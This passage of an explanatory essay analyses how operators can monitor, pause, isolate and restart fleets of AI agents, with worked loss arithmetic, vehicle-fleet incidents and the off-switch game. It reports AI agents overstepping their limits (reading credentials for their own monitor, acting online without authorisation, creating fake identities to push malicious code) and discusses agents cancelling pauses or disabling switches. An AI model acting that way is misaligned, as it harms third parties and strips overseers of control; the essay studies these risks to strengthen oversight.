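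$$S = S_0\,(1 - p_d\,p_e),$$

where *S* is the success rate and *S*<sub>0</sub> is the rate when nothing halts the agent. Wang's figures imply that the review catches about 71% of attacks. If every flag leads to a halt, the formula gives 0.483 × 0.29 ≈ 14%, which is within the measured range of 7% to 15%. Wang's practical point survives the correction, because a better detector makes no difference when *p*<sub>e</sub> is zero.

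Wang assumed a powerful attacker who could edit the agent's plan. With the harmful instruction hidden in a tool's output instead, the attack succeeded only 1.8% of the time, even without the halt.

Halting on a flag also requires software that can read the flag. In the 200-task test, attacks on Grok-4.3 still succeeded 31.7% of the time with halting switched on, which Wang attributes to verdicts that the software could not parse. A fail-closed framework would treat an unreadable verdict as an undecided check and halt, though this would probably stop more harmless runs too.

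### What false alarms cost

At 1,000 refunds a minute, the refund fleet takes 1.44 million actions a day. If a monitor wrongly flags 0.01% of them, it raises

$$1{,}440{,}000 \times 0.0001 = 144 \text{ false alarms a day},$$

or one every ten minutes. If each takes half an hour to investigate, they add up to 72 hours of work a day, enough for nine people on eight-hour shifts.

Suppose one refund in 100,000 comes from a faulty or hijacked agent, or about 14 a day, and the monitor catches 13 of them. Staff then receive 157 alarms a day, of which only 8% are real. With so many false alarms, they may start to dismiss alarms unread.

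An automatic stop removes that problem but makes it critical to choose how many agents each alarm stops. If each false alarm paused the whole fleet for ten minutes, the fleet would run for an average of ten minutes between pauses and be idle half the time. Pausing only the agent that caused the alarm would reduce the loss to about 0.2% of the fleet's working time.

A faulty agent loses the shop 40 dollars a minute, while pausing a healthy one delays two refunds a minute, which costs 10 cents a minute in goodwill. Pausing an agent before investigating therefore saves money if more than about one alarm in 400 is real, and at this shop about one in twelve is. Pausing the whole fleet because of one agent never saves money, since it costs about 50 dollars a minute and prevents at most 40 dollars a minute in losses.

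In a fleet-wide fault, many agents raise alarms at once, so the shop could pause the whole fleet automatically after five alarms within a minute. With 144 independent false alarms a day, chance alone would trigger this pause about once in five years. If someone reversed the eligibility test, a monitor that flagged only 1% of the wrong refunds would raise ten alarms a minute. But false alarms are not always independent. A change in the format of order records could make the monitor flag hundreds of correct refunds together. A half-hour pause would then cost $1,500, which is less than five seconds of a real fleet-wide fault would cost.

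All of this depends on a false-alarm rate that few published tests can confirm. The commercial models in Wang's test wrongly flagged an average of 1.6% of 50 harmless tasks. At that rate, each refund agent would cause a false alarm about every half hour and, with ten-minute pauses, sit idle about a quarter of the time. Fifty tasks are too few to measure a rate of 0.01%. To be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than that, the shop would need about 30,000 harmless actions with no false alarms. The fleet produces that many in half an hour, so the shop can run the monitor for a day without letting it stop anything and count the alarms.

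### Throttling, isolating, pausing and shutting down

Stops vary in how much of the fleet they cover and in how severe they are. Salesforce's MuleSoft sells a kill switch that can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a company's whole account, according to Axios. The table compares four levels of severity for the entire refund fleet.

| Response | What the shop does | Wrong refunds that still go out | Cost if the alarm is false |
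|---|---|---|---|
| Throttle | Cuts the fleet to 40 refunds a minute, each checked by one of 20 reviewers | Those the reviewers miss | 960 delayed refunds a minute |
| Isolate | Blocks the agents from the payment proxy and from one another but lets them run | Those already sent | 1,000 delayed refunds a minute |
| Pause | Halts the agents and keeps their state | Those already sent | 1,000 delayed refunds a minute, plus time to resume |
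| Shut down | Ends the agents' processes and revokes their credentials | Those already sent | 1,000 delayed refunds a minute, plus hours of rebuilding |

Without the reviewers, throttling makes little sense for this fleet. Cutting refunds to a tenth of the normal rate prevents 90% of the loss and causes 90% of the delay of a full pause. If preventing the loss is worth the delay, a full pause is better. Throttling helps when it brings the rate down to what people can check, or when the shop can let the most urgent refunds through first.

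Isolation lets staff watch what the agents try to do, which helps them find the fault. It suits agents with bad instructions. Pausing is safer when agents are trying to get around their controls, because an isolated agent keeps running and may find a connection that staff forgot to block.

In July, OpenAI widened its stops as staff learned more, from the active runs to the whole evaluation and then to the model family. Starting with a broad stop and then narrowing it limits the damage sooner. OpenAI partly did this after discovering the incident, when it paused its most advanced models in research work that could run code or use tools with internet access, then decided for each workload whether it could resume.

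### Automatic, one-person and two-person triggers

The shop also has to decide who may use each response. An automatic trigger acts on the monitor's alarm alone. A one-person trigger lets any authorised employee stop the fleet, while a two-person trigger requires two employees to agree.

| Trigger | Speed | Error | Abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic | Seconds | Acts on every false alarm and misses whatever the monitor misses | Anyone who can provoke the monitor can cause a stop |
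| One person | Minutes, if that person answers | Depends on one person's judgement | One stolen account or one angry employee is enough |
| Two people | As slow as the slower of the two | Fewer wrong stops, but more missed faults | An attacker needs two accounts or an accomplice |

Suppose two employees are on call and each independently answers a page within five minutes 90% of the time. They can stop the fleet within five minutes 99% of the time if either can act alone, but 81% of the time if both have to agree. A five-minute delay costs $100,000 when every refund is wrong.

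Requiring two employees to agree reduces wrong stops. If each wrongly orders a stop after 5% of false alarms, 144 false alarms a day lead to about seven wrong stops when one person decides. When two must agree, there is about one wrong stop every three days, provided that they judge independently. In practice, the second person may trust the first. Requiring agreement also makes real faults easier to miss. If each person recognises 95% of real faults, they both recognise a given fault only about 90% of the time.

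For this fleet, pausing too late does much more harm than pausing by mistake, so the shop should let the monitor pause single agents and let any on-call employee pause the whole fleet. A permanent shutdown destroys work and can wait a few minutes once a pause is in place, so it can require two people. If many agents raise alarms and nobody responds within two minutes, the control plane should pause the fleet automatically.

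Employees also have to know beforehand that they may use the switch. An engineer who could stop the fleet but fears blame for a false alarm may look for a manager first. After July, OpenAI promised to clarify who may pause activity, isolate systems, notify outsiders and approve a restart. The 30-minute rule helps too, because an employee who pauses uncertain work is following the procedure.

### An attacker at the switch

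An attacker can use a switch that stops 500 agents at once to cause an outage. Someone who steals an employee's account and pauses the refund fleet for an hour delays 60,000 refunds, which costs about $3,000. The same attack on the ambulance dispatcher could kill people. The more harm a sudden stop can do, the stronger the case for requiring a second person to approve it or for having a human team that can take over immediately.

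An attacker may be able to pause the fleet without an account. If five alarms in a minute trigger a pause, five fake customers can send messages written to set off the monitor. The shop can make this harder by counting only alarms about refunds that agents actually request, for customers with no visible connection to one another, but someone with many stolen customer accounts could still succeed.

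The 30-minute rule is open to a similar attack. Four people who each need half an hour per alarm can clear eight alarms in an hour. An attacker who causes 20 alarms in that time leaves 12 unresolved, and under the rule staff should pause the work behind each one. If staff dismissed alarms to clear the backlog instead, the attacker could hide a real intrusion among the false ones. Limiting each pause to the agent or job that raised the alarm keeps the outage small.

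A fail-closed stop service is a target for attackers. Anyone who disables Control Room halts the research models that depend on it, without forging a stop order. OpenAI accepts this risk for research, where an outage mainly delays experiments. Raj reports that the models that serve customers run on separate infrastructure with its own systems for taking a model offline.

The attacker could also be one of the agents. In July, agents read secrets that included credentials for the tool that monitored them. If a fleet's stop credentials are in the same store, an agent that gains access could cancel a pause, or pause the agents that check its work. The shop should keep the stop credentials where no agent's computer can reach them, and notify everyone on call whenever someone uses the switch.

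## When stopping is unsafe, and how work restarts

A safe state is a condition in which a halted system does no further harm. A refund agent is in a safe state between refunds, because if the shop pauses it then, customers wait but nothing else goes wrong. But an aircraft in flight has no safe state until it lands, and an agent converting a shop's customer database to a new format may have none until it finishes. Suppose someone kills that agent after it has converted 600,000 of a million addresses. If the delivery software can read either format but not a mixture, no parcel leaves until somebody completes or reverses the conversion.

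Some states are safe only for a short time. The ambulance dispatcher can halt for five seconds, for example, but not for ten minutes unless a person takes over.

### Stop categories for machines

Industrial machinery has the same problem. Cutting power to a crane's electromagnet, for example, drops the load. IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, therefore defines three categories of stop. Schneider Electric, which makes industrial controls, describes them in terms of power to the actuators, the parts that move the machine. An operator of agents can treat credentials and network access as the equivalent of power.

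| Category | On a machine | For a software agent | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cut the power at once | Revoke the credentials, cut the network and kill the process | Half-finished work |
| 1 | Stop under control, then cut the power | Finish or reverse the current job, then revoke the credentials | No half-finished work, if the harness behaves correctly |
| 2 | Stop under control and keep the power on | Pause the agent and leave its credentials working | An agent that can act again at once |

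A machine builder chooses between them by assessing the risks. *Stop Category*, a guide from the sensor manufacturer wenglor, allows categories 0 and 1 in an emergency but restricts category 2 to changes of operating mode. Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* explains that a robot arm in a category 2 stop stays on its planned path and keeps its drive power, which makes it convenient to resume. A paused agent with live credentials is just as convenient to resume, but only the harness prevents it from acting. In an emergency, the shop should pause the agent and then revoke its credentials.

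Category 1 also relies on the harness for a few seconds, so the shop needs a deadline. For example, if an agent has not finished its current job after ten seconds, the control plane can revoke its credentials anyway. Even a category 0 stop takes time on a machine, and Schneider Electric warns people to stay out of the area while the machine coasts to a halt. Similarly, refunds that an agent has already sent to the payment service may still go through after the agent is stopped.

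### A car that moved after it had stopped

Regulators of driverless cars use the term "minimal risk condition" for a stable state, usually stopped or parked, that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot continue. The car's own software can put it in this state, and according to the California Code of Regulations, a remote operator may also be able to. Some risk remains, because a stopped car can still be in danger or endanger others.

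On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw them into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the driverless car braked hard, hit the pedestrian and stopped. Its software wrongly classified the crash as a side collision and made the car pull over. The car dragged the pedestrian 20 feet, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

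Pulling over makes sense after many collisions, because a car stopped in a traffic lane may cause another one. In this case, the car should have stayed where it was. Its software had a wrong description of the crash, so it tried to move the car to a safer position and put the pedestrian at risk of further injury.

Software that cleans up after an agent stops can fail in the same way. If it wrongly treats a refund as failed, it may pay the customer again. It should act only on facts it has checked with the outside service, and otherwise leave the work alone and alert a person.

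### Waymo in the San Francisco power cut

Two years later, Waymo's cars caused trouble by waiting. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to almost a third of San Francisco. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker before proceeding. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but they sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and cars waited in the road for answers.

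The State Assembly's paper counts 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. City dispatchers called Waymo 31 times to have cars moved, and one call stayed on hold for 53 minutes. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) reports more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but this is probably a count of stops, because Waymo had just over 800 cars in the whole Bay Area, according to Jacobs in *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark*. SFCTA also reports that people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

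Waymo designed a fail-closed check with people as the fallback. This works when cars need help at different times, but the power cut made hundreds of cars need it at once, for the same reason. Waymo adopted the check early in its deployment and is now changing it to suit a larger fleet. It is also giving cars information about regional power cuts so they can cross dark junctions more decisively. This should shorten the queue for human help, but it also removes some human checks when traffic is unusually chaotic. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo declined to disclose how many remote operators it has for each car.

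Stopping may be safe for one car but unsafe for a fleet. A single stopped car is a nuisance, but Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warns that hundreds could block roads after an earthquake or during a fire. Waymo eventually suspended its service, told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves. Some robotaxis were blocking others, and Stanford CIS, an internet law centre at the university, points out that particular cars may have to move before the rest can. AI agents that wait for one another's results would similarly need to restart in a particular order.

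### Baidu's fleet in Wuhan

More than 100 robotaxis run by the Chinese company Baidu stopped in Wuhan on the evening of 31 March 2026. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026), some passengers were afraid to get out because their cars had stopped in the middle lane of a ring road, with traffic passing on both sides. Police reported no injuries and blamed a system malfunction.

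The route to human help also failed for some passengers. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026), one passenger's emergency calls from the car kept disconnecting, and he had to ring customer service more than 20 times to get an answer. The report attributes the stoppage to a fault in Baidu's cloud systems. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) cites an unnamed industry source who thinks the cars' safety checks probably stopped them deliberately. Baidu had not published the cause by early September. If the source is right, the cars stopped as designed, but the designers had not planned for a fault that stopped cars in fast traffic.

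Leases could stop a fleet of agents in a similar way, because they all run out if the control plane fails. The harness can prepare by taking no new work once a lease has 30 seconds left. It then has time to finish or reverse the current job before its permission expires.

### California's orders to leave an area

In some emergencies, a vehicle has to move before it can safely stop. California (2024) adopted a law, effective 1 July 2026, that lets emergency officials, including police officers, firefighters and dispatchers, send a "geofencing" message to the operator of a driverless fleet. The message specifies an area and a duration, which the official can extend. Within two minutes of receiving the message, the operator must direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area.

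The two-minute limit applies only to issuing the direction. The law sets no deadline for the last car to leave, so a company could comply while its cars were still stuck in traffic in front of a fire station. The direction also has to reach the cars, and Axios reports that the San Francisco power cut knocked out mobile networks as well as traffic lights.

The law also covers individual cars: the company must answer emergency officials' calls within 30 seconds, and its remote operator must be able to immobilise a car, move it as an official directs or let the official move it. California's new regulations also require companies to describe how a car reaches a minimal risk condition and how it comes to a controlled stop if it can't reach one.

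An operator of agents could use the same kind of limited order. If engineers are repairing the customer database, the operator can use the control plane to instruct every agent to stay out of it for an hour while other work continues.

### Half-finished work

Some jobs leave outside records misleading if they stop halfway. Suppose a refund agent takes six seconds and four steps to refund a customer for a damaged parcel.

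| Seconds | Step | Compensation |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | Mark the order "refunded" in the shop's records | Reopen the claim |
| 1–2 | Cancel the replacement parcel | Order the parcel again |
| 2–4 | Send the refund to the payment service | Ask the customer to return the money |
| 4–6 | Tell the customer by e-mail | Send a correction |

Compensation is a second action that offsets the first without undoing it. A customer who receives a correction has still read the wrong e-mail. Some compensations also depend on what other people do. The customer may refuse to return the money, or the replacement item may have sold out.

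At 1,000 refunds a minute, about 100 claims are part-way through these steps at any moment. Killing every agent at once would leave about 33 claims recorded as refunded or about to be, with no payment sent. Another 33 would have a payment in progress, and in the last 33 the customer would have the money but no e-mail.

Here is how the shop could recover one claim if the stop arrives at the two-second mark, when the customer has neither a refund nor a replacement:

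1. A recovery program reads the agent's log and finds that the first two steps are complete.
2. It asks the payment service whether a refund exists under the claim's unique key. The answer is no.
3. It tells the payment service to reject that key from now on, in case a delayed request arrives.
4. It compensates in reverse order, beginning with the replacement parcel. The warehouse has none left, so this fails.
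5. It leaves the claim closed to agents and hands it to a member of staff, with the log and a list of what remains undone.
6. The member of staff decides that the customer is owed the money, pays it by hand and records the payment against the claim, so that a restarted agent will not pay it again.

If the payment service had found a refund in the second step, the program would instead have continued and sent the e-mail. If the service had not responded, the program should have changed nothing and called a person immediately.

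The recovery program needs its own credentials, because a stop that revokes every token would otherwise disable it too. The faulty agents should not repair the damage themselves. An agent with a reversed eligibility test would treat the wrong refunds as correct and try to recover the correct ones.

The shop can avoid most of this repair work by stopping agents at safe checkpoints, where no step is half done and the harness has saved the agent's state. If the only checkpoint comes at the end of a claim, the stop takes up to six seconds longer, and the 33 refunds not yet sent go out. If all of them are wrong, the shop loses about 670 dollars. That is a reasonable loss to accept to avoid 100 unfinished claims, but an agent that is deleting customer records should stop at once.

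Better design can also create safe states. The agent that converts addresses could write them to a new table in batches of 10,000, each in a database transaction, which applies either all of its changes or none. The delivery software would read the old table until someone had verified the new one. Killing the agent would then lose at most one batch of work, and parcels would continue to leave. In the refund sequence, the first step could record "refund pending" instead of "refunded", so the record would still be true if the agent stopped before paying.

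### Switching off a model that others rely on

When a developer switches off a widely used model, every customer's agents stop, including those that work correctly. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*, Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warns that this could disrupt business processes overnight. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security, also a security company, thinks smaller firms are at greater risk because many are likely to depend on the same models. Neither estimates the harm, which would depend mainly on whether people could take over the agents' work. A clinic that has replaced its telephone staff with agents may be unable to answer its patients on the first morning, whereas a marketing team can write its own copy for a week.

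Guccione recommends that a business list the models it uses and the processes that depend on them, then make a fallback plan for the most important processes. Barlet recommends alternative models, which the shop would have to test beforehand with its own harness and instructions.

A fallback that works for one customer may fail when everybody uses it. If the withdrawn model handled 60% of all requests, the remaining suppliers would have to handle two and a half times their usual load. Customers who can wait should therefore plan to wait, which leaves capacity for those who can't.

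The developer can reduce the harm by switching off the most dangerous abilities first. If agents are misusing tools, it could block tool use but keep providing text answers, so the clinic's staff could still look things up. It could also exempt emergency services until people take over. But each exemption leaves part of the danger in place, and an attacker with access to an exempt account could continue.

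### Evidence and fresh credentials before a restart

Before restarting, an operator needs evidence that it has found and fixed the fault. After the October 2023 collision, Cruise spent about three weeks searching its driving data and running simulations. It estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. It paused its driverless fleet on 26 October and recalled the software in 950 vehicles.

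Ordinary test driving could not have confirmed the repair. Under California's new rules, most driverless cars need 50,000 test miles before a permit. Even at the higher of Cruise's estimated rates, the chance of meeting the fault in that distance is

$$1 - e^{-50{,}000/10{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.5\%.$$

Replaying the original event is far more informative. Cruise reported that the car would have remained stationary with its update. It installed the update on its supervised test cars first and promised to install it on the driverless fleet before restarting. The refund shop can similarly disable payments, rerun the wrong refunds with corrected instructions, and compare the results with staff decisions.

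The shop should then issue new credentials, because an agent or an attacker may have copied the old ones. It also has to resolve every refund with an unknown result before an agent retries it, since a resumed run may repeat a step. Finally, it needs to check the queue, because staff may have paid some customers by hand during the pause and other customers may have withdrawn their claims.

The restart control should be separate from the stop button. Control Design's *How machines stop in emergency situations* notes that a category 0 stop requires a reset to the initial state. Releasing a machine's emergency stop normally only allows a restart, and someone still has to start the machine. A shared flag that restarts all 500 agents when someone changes it to "run" lacks that second step. The shop could instead require every agent to pass the launch gate again.

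### Returning in stages

A one-hour pause leaves the refund fleet with 60,000 waiting claims, while 1,000 new ones arrive every minute. If all 500 agents return at their limit of four refunds a minute, they handle 2,000 a minute and clear the backlog in

$$\frac{60{,}000}{2{,}000 - 1{,}000} = 60 \text{ minutes}.$$

This doubles the normal load on the payment service, which may not cope. During Google Cloud's outage in June 2025, restarting tasks overloaded a database and delayed recovery. The shop should find out beforehand what request rate the payment service can handle and spread the agents' first requests over several minutes.

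Restarting in stages takes longer but limits the damage if the repair has failed. In the example below, each of the first three stages lasts ten minutes, and the last column covers the case where every refund is still wrong.

| Agents | Refunds a minute | Claims waiting at the end | Loss in ten minutes if the fault remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 69,800 | $4,000 |
| 50 | 200 | 77,800 | $40,000 |
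| 200 | 800 | 79,800 | $160,000 |
| 500 | 2,000 | None after 80 minutes | $400,000 |

The backlog takes 110 minutes to clear instead of 60. But if staff check the first 200 refunds before the second stage, the shop finds out whether the repair works with at most 4,000 dollars at risk.

Baidu also appears to have returned to Wuhan in stages. 凤凰网科技 reported on 3 August, about four months after the stoppage, that passengers could order cars in three districts. FintecDaily describes these as outlying areas with simpler traffic and says users in one waited a long time without getting a car. Starting with easy work limits the harm but gives little evidence of how the fleet will perform in the city centre. The refund shop's first five agents should therefore handle a sample of every kind of claim, including the difficult ones.

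### Who may lift a pause

A mistaken pause of the refund fleet costs about 50 dollars a minute, but a mistaken restart can cost 20,000. If *q* is the probability that the fault remains, running the whole fleet is better than waiting only when

$$20{,}000\,q < 50\,(1-q),$$

which means that *q* must be below about 0.25%. An employee who pauses the fleet needs a reasonable suspicion, whereas the person who lifts the pause needs to be almost certain, or to begin with a few agents and check their work.

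The two decisions also put different pressures on people. The manager of the refund team is responsible for the growing backlog, and so has a motive to believe the repair works. In July 2026, OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations two days after containing a breach, and its agents attacked Hugging Face four days later. Before lifting a pause, the shop could require approval from both the fleet's owner and someone outside the refund team who has seen the test results. No agent should be able to lift a pause, including one that helped diagnose the fault.

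In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), not the company, decides whether a company with a suspended autonomous vehicle permit can restart. Under the DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* regulations, the company can request a hearing, where it must show why the suspension should not continue. The suspension stays in force until the DMV decides. Cruise, for example, never regained its driverless permit. The DMV can also impose narrower limits, such as fewer cars, shorter hours or a smaller area, and a company can ask it to lift them by submitting data on how it has corrected the problem.

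Chinese authorities controlled a wider restart after the Wuhan stoppage. The Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* reports, citing unnamed sources, that they stopped issuing new licences to any company and suspended Baidu's service in Wuhan during an investigation. *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (San Vicente, 2026) reports that they were allowing new licences again by late July.

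A geofencing order, by contrast, ends when its time runs out unless an official extends it. That suits a fire, since the official can estimate how long the fire will last and an unnecessary closure ends by itself. A pause for an unexplained fault should continue until someone with the authority to lift it has seen evidence of a repair. The shop can schedule a review so that people don't forget the pause, and leave the agents stopped if nobody attends.

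## Why interruptibility is made a condition of autonomy

Before restarting a paused fleet, a careful operator wants evidence that someone has fixed the fault. Some writers also want proof, before the first launch, that the operator can stop the fleet. They ask for interruptibility, which means that an operator can halt an agent at any time, soon enough to limit harm, without the agent preventing it.

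In a 1951 radio talk, quoted in *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), Alan Turing imagined people controlling machines by "turning off the power at strategic moments". Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues applied the idea to agents built on language models in a 2023 OpenAI white paper, *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, which calls interruptibility "a critical backstop". They suggest that companies that deploy agents could be required to let users shut an agent down at any time, either completely or for one kind of action, such as payments. Users should also be able to stop any sub-agents the agent has started.

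Homeland Security Newswire takes the stricter position that organisations should give agents no access to their systems until they are sure the agents will obey an order to stop.

1. Nobody can fully verify an agent's behaviour in advance.
2. Errors in a fleet are correlated and fast.
3. A stop can prevent some of the harm after it has begun.
4. An operator can't rely on a stop that it first builds during an incident.
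5. An operator should therefore give its agents no more authority than a demonstrated stop can contain.

These steps apply even if agents don't resist being stopped. Refund agents with a reversed eligibility test might obey every stop order, but the shop would still need a way to give one.

### What testing before launch can't rule out

Shavit and colleagues give two reasons for the first premise. Researchers are only beginning to learn how training choices affect a model's behaviour, so a developer can't guarantee what the model will do. Agents also carry out long sequences of actions, in which small failure rates add up. If an agent gets each step right 99.9% of the time, it completes a ten-step task without error 99% of the time, but a 1,000-step task only 37% of the time. This assumes that errors are independent and that the agent never corrects them.

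Verifying the tools instead of the model gives an operator valuable guarantees, but only about what a fixed rule can express. If the payment service rejects every refund above 50 dollars and pays only to the card used for the order, no model can break those two limits through that service. The service would still allow a 20-dollar refund to a customer who is owed nothing. To block it, the service would have to check whether the customer is owed the money, which is the job the shop gave to the agent.

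An agent may also find a way around a limit. Shavit and colleagues describe an agent that is not allowed to take an action but persuades a person by e-mail to take it. Verified tools therefore reduce the range of possible harm, but they don't remove the need for a way to stop the agent.

### Faults that reach many agents at once

The second premise matters because a single cause can make many agents fail at once and overwhelm the people who act as the fallback, as the San Francisco power cut did at Waymo. Shavit and colleagues add that extra staff are hard to justify beforehand. If a company's loan-approval chatbot normally fails 1% of the time, the company has no evidence from ordinary operation that it will need enough people for a day when the chatbot fails every time.

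Releasing changes in stages weakens the premise, but it doesn't help with a fault that is already in every agent and hasn't yet been triggered, like CrowdStrike's missing field. Hostile messages can have a similar effect. Shavit and colleagues cite evidence that a prompt which corrupts one model often works on others with similar training.

### Harm that a stop can still prevent

How much harm a stop can prevent depends on how quickly the harm occurs. The refund fault causes losses steadily, so stopping it after five minutes instead of 30 saves $500,000. An agent that deletes the only copy of a customer database does all its damage in one action, so no stop order can arrive in time.

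Payments an agent has already sent fall between these two cases, because the shop can withdraw only those that have not passed their commit point.

This objection does not refute the third premise, which claims only that a stop prevents some harm. To prevent the rest, the operator has to limit the agent's authority. Shavit and colleagues recommend that a person approve an action beforehand if even a small chance of error is unacceptable, as with a large, irreversible transfer. Reviewers pay less attention as approvals multiply, so the shop should require approval only for the few actions that need it.

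It can be hard to credit a stop with preventing harm, as a case from the UK's AI Security Institute shows. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* reports that the institute deliberately gave agents internet access in a cyber evaluation, and that in 10 of the 122 runs they did things online that nobody had authorised. To get malicious code accepted into a public software project, one of them created fake identities, but a human maintainer refused the code. After detecting unusual data transfers on 28 July 2026, the institute ended the runs and isolated the machines within an hour. It found no resulting harm outside the test. The maintainer had kept the malicious code out, though the stop may have prevented further attempts.

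*The Law of Stop* used two language models to classify 1,213 incidents of AI harm and found no stop in roughly 80% of them. Where a stop was possible but absent in an agentic system, the reason was usually that the system lacked the technical means. The 80% figure doesn't measure how often stops work, because a collection of harmful incidents probably leaves out many that a quick stop kept harmless.

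### Why the stop has to exist beforehand

*The Law of Stop* recounts that in June 2026 the US government unexpectedly ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Access returned in stages, ending on 1 July. The company could switch the models off, but it lacked the narrower stop that the order called for. A shop that can only stop all 500 of its refund agents at once would have the same problem if 100 of them were faulty.

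Stopping agents can also become too disruptive once an operator has dismissed the people who could take over their work. Shavit and colleagues compare this to the electric grid, which nobody can shut down without very serious consequences.

Operators can often improvise a stop, usually by changing a password or switching off a machine, and that may be enough for one agent on one computer. But nobody knows in advance how long an improvised stop will take or what it will miss. Without a measured stopping time, operators can't work out how much they stand to lose. In July 2026, OpenAI's staff reported that they had shut down a whole model family, and then found one version still running six days later.

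### False confidence and the value of prevention

Some critics accept most of this argument but dislike its conclusion. Popovski, a policy adviser at the Governance Institute of Australia, argues that a "big red button" mentality undermines accountability, and that organisations should focus on preventing agents from acting badly. Gulf News' *AI's kill switch* adds that a quiet dashboard can make a problem seem over while connected services are still carrying out earlier instructions.

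People may also fail to use a switch that works. *The Law of Stop* describes a February 2026 accident in which a man got caught at the bottom of an escalator at a station near Boston. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button before a transit employee stopped the escalator, and the man died ten days later.

These are good reasons to distrust an untested switch. The operator should therefore have to demonstrate a stop with the people who would use it. A successful demonstration could still make the operator careless, so it should set its loss limit before it learns the result.

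Popovski's preference for prevention is harder to answer, because prevention may well save more. Suppose the refund shop has two fleet-wide faults a year, each lasting 30 minutes, at a total cost of $1.2 million. If better review of instructions halved the number of faults, it would save $600,000. Stopping each fault within five minutes would save $1 million. But review that prevented nine faults in ten would save slightly more, $1.08 million.

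The stop is a more practical launch condition than better review, because the shop can measure the stopping time in an afternoon, while finding out whether better review has reduced faults from two a year to one takes years. The shop still needs prevention as well, because only prevention protects against harm that a single action can do.

In IT Brew's *Why an AI 'kill switch' is complicated*, Jason Rebholz of the security company Evoke Security calls a universal kill switch for AI nearly impossible to implement and recommends that companies control their own agents. Under the argument above, each operator only has to show that it can stop its own fleet, which requires no more than the control Rebholz recommends.

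### Turning the conclusion into a limit

The conclusion becomes a rule that an operator can apply:

$$N \times r \times L \times T \le \text{loss limit},$$

where *N* is the number of agents, *r* is the number of actions each takes per minute, *L* is the loss per action and *T* is the time to stop in minutes. The left-hand side is the fleet's exposure. For the refund fleet with a five-minute stop, it is

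$$500 \times 2 \times 20 \text{ dollars} \times 5 = 100{,}000 \text{ dollars}.$$

This covers only losses after the decision to halt. If the shop takes a day to notice the fault, the agents pay wrong refunds for 1,440 minutes before the five-minute stop starts, and the total loss is 28.9 million dollars.

An operator therefore has to include detection and decision time in *T*. With a loss limit of $100,000 and a day to detect a fault, the shop could safely run only one agent, because each would lose $57,800 before it stopped.

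A hold on refunds, which delays the commit point, also reduces the exposure. With a hold of *H* minutes, it is

$$N \times r \times L \times (T - H),$$

or zero if *H* is longer than *T*. A one-day hold would bring the exposure back to $100,000, but every customer would wait a day longer for their money.

The table shows how the exposure changes with other assumptions.

| Situation | Exposure |
|---|---|
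| 500 agents at their normal rate, five minutes in total | $100,000 |
| The same, but each agent pays its maximum of four 50-dollar refunds a minute | $500,000 |
| The fault reaches only 100 agents at their normal rate | $20,000 |
| A day to detect the fault, then a five-minute stop | $28.9 million |
| The same, with a one-day hold on refunds | $100,000 |

An attacker who takes over the agents could use their maximum limits, so the shop should base its calculation on those limits unless it is sure that only honest mistakes can occur. It can count 100 agents instead of 500 only for faults that can't spread beyond those 100.

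The rule also fails when a single action can cause more damage than the limit allows, because even an immediate stop may come too late. The operator then has to require approval for that action or forbid it.

The loss limit should include harm to other people. An operator that counts only its own losses could run a very dangerous fleet, because customers or outsiders would bear most of the loss. The limit covers only one incident, so an operator that expects several a year should set it lower.

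The launch gate can enforce the rule by adding up the declared limits of every running agent before it approves another. If the limit is $100,000 and the total time is five minutes, the gate would refuse the 501st agent running at the normal rate. If engineers halved the total time, it could accept 1,000 agents. Operators can use the same approach for harms other than payments. Tsipursky, in *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*, recommends an "authority budget" that also sets what an agent may read, change, send or deploy.

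### When an agent has a reason to allow a stop

The exposure rule treats the time to stop as fixed, but a capable agent might be able to lengthen it by disabling the switch. Researchers have studied when an agent would have a reason to do this, and the basic worry is that almost any goal gives it one. For example, a robot sent to fetch coffee can't bring it back if someone switches the robot off.

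Hadfield-Menell and colleagues examined this in a simple game between a human and a robot. The robot aims to do what is best for the human but isn't certain what that is. It can act at once and bypass the off switch, propose the action and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, the human either allows the action or switches the robot off. Switching off is worth 0.

Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth

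$$0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times (-10) = 2.$$

If a reliable human can veto the bad case, waiting is worth

$$0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times 0 = 6.$$

The robot gains by leaving the switch alone, because it learns from the human's choice whether the action is good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, with a perfectly rational human, the robot never does worse by waiting for the human's decision, and does strictly better if it thinks the action could turn out well or badly.

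Humans make mistakes, however. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability *q*, a good action goes ahead with probability 1 − *q* and a bad one with probability *q*, so waiting is worth

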